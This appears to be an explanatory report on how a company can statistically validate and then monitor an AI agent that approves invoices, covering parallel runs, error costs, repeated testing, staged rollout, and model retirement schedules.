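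The same gap affects the bound on serious errors. The company can claim 3,000 clean invoices only if somebody has checked all 3,000. If the manager checks the disagreements and a sample of 300 matches, and finds no serious errors in the sample, the bound on serious errors among the matches is 1%, not 0.1%. She could instead check every invoice above £5,000 and sample the rest, because only a large invoice can produce a serious error.

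### Weighing errors by their cost

The agent made fewer errors than the clerk on the 120 disputed invoices, but not all errors cost the same. Approving a bad invoice costs the company £600 on average, while holding a good one costs about £15 for a phone call and an apology.

| | Bad invoices approved | Good invoices held | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 45 errors | 9 | 36 | £5,940 |
| Clerk, 75 errors | 3 | 72 | £2,880 |

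On these figures, the agent is more accurate than the clerk but costs the company twice as much, so accuracy alone is a poor condition for cutover. The company could let the agent approve only the invoices it handles well, such as those under £1,000 with a matching order and delivery record, and leave the rest to the clerk.

To choose such a rule, the company needs to know how accurate the clerk is on the invoices the agent passes on. Suppose the agent decides 70% of invoices alone and gets 99.5% of them right. If the clerk gets 94% of the rest right, together they get about 98% of all invoices right. But the clerk now receives only the awkward invoices, and if she gets 85% of those right, the combined figure falls to about 95%.

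The agent also has to recognise which cases it is likely to get wrong. *READY or Not* tested 16 AI systems on audits of medical records. Two of them were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For system and reviewers together to reach a target of 76%, people had to check 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

A rule chosen because it did best on a set of invoices will usually do slightly worse on new ones. *READY or Not* therefore requires a new set of cases after any change to the rule. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using the pilot cases themselves. Its method tests all the candidate rules together, corrects for how many there are, and picks the one that releases the most answers without review while keeping errors among those answers below a set limit.

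### Looking at the results more than once

The company should write down its conditions for cutover before the run starts, including how often it will check the results. If it applied McNemar's test every week for ten weeks and stopped at the first p-value below 5%, it would wrongly find a difference between two equally good decision-makers about 19% of the time. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the chance of a false result approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

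Two remedies are common. A company that plans three equally spaced looks can require p below 0.022 at each, which keeps the overall risk at 5%, and the agent's 0.006 would pass. A company that wants to look whenever it likes can use "anytime-valid" methods, which widen the margins of error so that the result holds whenever the test stops. Such a test usually needs more data than one with a single planned look. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software company Adobe built one of these methods into a product for business customers.

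Checking the results more than once also weakens the rule of three. Suppose the company plans to stop after 3,000 clean invoices, but the agent makes one serious error. One error in 4,740 invoices also gives a bound of 0.1%, so the company might extend the run and accept the agent if it makes no second error. Each calculation is correct on its own, but the agent now has two chances to pass, and an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the company plans both chances from the start, it can keep that figure at 5% by accepting the agent after 3,500 clean invoices, or after 5,200 with no more than one serious error, as long as errors do not cluster by supplier.

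Five per cent is only a convention. Kaur shows how to derive a stricter standard by comparing how bad each kind of mistake would be. If accepting an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the company starts with even odds between a rate of 0.05% and one of 0.1%, it needs 9,204 clean cases to favour the lower rate strongly enough. Collecting them would take this company more than nine weeks.

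### Moving a small share first

Once the agent meets the conditions, the company lets the agent's decisions take effect for a randomly chosen tenth of suppliers. It should assign whole suppliers, not individual invoices, because otherwise the agent might receive one copy of a bill and the clerk the other, and neither would notice the duplicate.

The fallback is to send all invoices to the clerk again. Changing the setting takes a minute, but the work takes 33 hours a week, so the fallback works only while the clerk has those hours free. The company can test it by sending her everything for a day without warning. It can also hold approved payments for a few days, which gives it time to reverse a batch of wrong approvals.

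### When another week is no longer worth it

Once the parallel run has covered the planned number of invoices and the planned events, the company can ask whether another week would pay for itself. A week costs about £1,000: £700 for the clerk's work that the agent could have taken over, and £300 for the manager's review of about 60 disagreements.

The benefit comes from finding new faults before they cost money. The company can estimate how many more it is likely to find with Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of kinds of fault seen exactly once. Suppose that after 3,000 invoices the manager has seen six such kinds. The chance that the next invoice shows a new kind is about 6 ÷ 3,000, so the next 1,000 invoices should reveal about two. If a fault that surfaces after cutover costs £1,500 on average, another week saves about £3,000, and the company should continue.

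After 6,000 invoices, only three kinds of fault have occurred exactly once. From this, the company can expect to find half a new kind of fault, on average, in the next week. At an average of £1,500 per fault, that is worth £750, less than the £1,000 another week of the parallel run costs, so the company can stop. The £1,500 average comes from faults the company has already seen, and it could be far too low for a fraud that costs £200,000. A few more ordinary weeks are unlikely to include such a fraud, so the company should guard against it by limiting what the agent may approve and testing the agent with invented fraud attempts.

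### Which changes restart the count

When the manager finds a fault and the developers correct it, the evidence gathered so far describes the agent before the correction. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) shows one way to handle this, using a program that checks a working AI agent's output for plausible fabrications. In its first live run, the program raised false alarms about star ratings that were legitimately repetitive. The developers corrected the rule the same day and reran their earlier tests before starting the official 26-day trial, under rules they had set beforehand. The program raised no alarms during the trial, which showed that the false alarms had stopped but not that it would catch a real fabrication. The evidence for that came from earlier tests, in which it caught all six faults the developers had deliberately introduced.

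Not every change to the agent should require the company to start testing again from the beginning. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for keeping AI evaluations valid, proposes a register that records which model, instructions, tools and permissions each piece of evidence depends on. A change may then require no action, a review by a person, or a new test. The table applies that idea to the invoice agent.

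| Change | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| New layout for the weekly report | None, if the code that makes decisions is identical |
| Lower limit on what the agent may approve | Keep the evidence for invoices still below the limit |
| New instruction about foreign sales tax | Rerun stored invoices, and restart for foreign suppliers |
| Order database changes what a field means | Restart for every invoice that uses the field |
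| New language model | Restart for all the agent's decisions |
| Power to change suppliers' bank details | Keep the old evidence, and test the new power separately |

The third row needs care because a new instruction can change decisions it was not meant to affect. If the rerun changes any decision on domestic invoices, the company should restart the count for those invoices too.

Evidence about fixed limits can remain valid even when the agent's language model is replaced. If ordinary software blocks every approval above £1,000, it does so whichever model the agent uses. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies a similar principle to AI systems that analyse data, where a new model or instruction needs no further evidence if the system can still choose only among permitted methods and the original validation covered every choice it could make.

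Some changes happen without anyone at the company deciding on them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists the agent's accumulated memory, altered tools and shifts in the workload as reasons old evidence stops applying. It recommends stating in advance what would make the evidence expire. For the invoice company, that might be a new accounting system or a month in which more than a tenth of invoices come from new suppliers.

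A restart need not take as long as the original run. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that the task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules can often be reused. The company can run a new model over the stored invoices in an afternoon and review only the decisions that changed. Because the developers may have used some of those invoices to write their corrections, the company should keep back about 1,000 that they have never seen, and follow the rerun with a shorter live run.

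### Twelve months with one model

In lending, the outcome window alone can last 12 months, about as long as some language models remain available. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and it usually sets the earliest possible retirement date one year after release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it on 5 August 2026. If an agent built on it had approved a loan on the first day, that loan's 12-month window would have ended on the day Anthropic retired the model, and the windows for later loans would have ended after that.

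| | Time |
|---|---|
| Invoice run with 3,500 to 5,200 invoices | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's minimum notice of retirement | 60 days |
| Gap between new Claude Opus versions, February to September 2026 | 6 to 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's minimum notice for general models | 6 months |
| Life of Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months |
| Life of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months |
| Outcome window for a consumer loan | 12 months |

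OpenAI promises three months' notice for specialised versions of its models, longer for general models, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the results before switching, which is in effect a short parallel run.

A firm does not have to adopt each new version when it appears, so when its current model is retired matters more than how often new ones are released. The invoice company can stay on one model for most of a year, and 60 days is enough to test a replacement if it starts promptly. A lender with a 12-month window can't finish testing a model this way. It can instead test its whole process for updating the agent, as lenders can with models that retrain themselves, or use the agent only for steps whose results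 it learns quickly, such as reading payslips.

A supplier may change how customers can use a model even while the model stays in service. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting from the newest version of its programming interface. Developers had used the setting to make a model's answers vary less from one run to the next. If the invoice agent relied on it, the company would have to retest the agent after moving to the new interface, including how often it repeats its own decisions.

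### Shorter runs with closer monitoring

Because models change so often, some researchers prefer to start sooner and monitor more closely. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* cites Rosenthal and colleagues, who argue that a single trial of a fixed model is increasingly unrealistic for AI in medicine. They would let developers update a model during a trial, within the trial's rules and with continuous monitoring. At the invoice company, a six-month parallel run would cost about £26,000 and might end just as the vendor announced the model's retirement. Letting the agent handle a tenth of suppliers live would also show how suppliers respond to its decisions.

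*When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that monitoring cannot replace evidence gathered before launch. It also argues that if models change too fast for a firm to test them, the proposed use may be impractical, and old evidence does not become valid by default. The invoice company has a practical reason to agree, because the parallel run gives it a second decision to compare on every invoice, while after cutover it can find errors only through spot checks and complaints. Complaints are an uneven source of evidence, since suppliers who have been underpaid complain more readily than those who have been paid twice.

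Suppose an update makes the agent wrongly approve 0.5% of invoices, or five a week, at £600 each. The time it takes to be 95% sure of finding at least one depends on how many invoices the clerk still decides independently.

| Invoices the clerk decides each week | Time to find the fault | Bad approvals by then | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 weeks | 60 | £36,000 |
| 300 | 2 weeks | 10 | £6,000 |
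| 1,000 (full parallel run) | About 3 working days | 3, all stopped before payment | None |

A short run is therefore reasonable for small invoices, because the company can limit each approval, delay payment and recover most mistaken payments. It is much harder to justify for an agent that prescribes medicine or refuses loans. To keep checking the agent, the clerk might decide 50 invoices a week in ordinary months, which would take less than two hours, and 300 a week for the first two weeks after any change to the model or its instructions.
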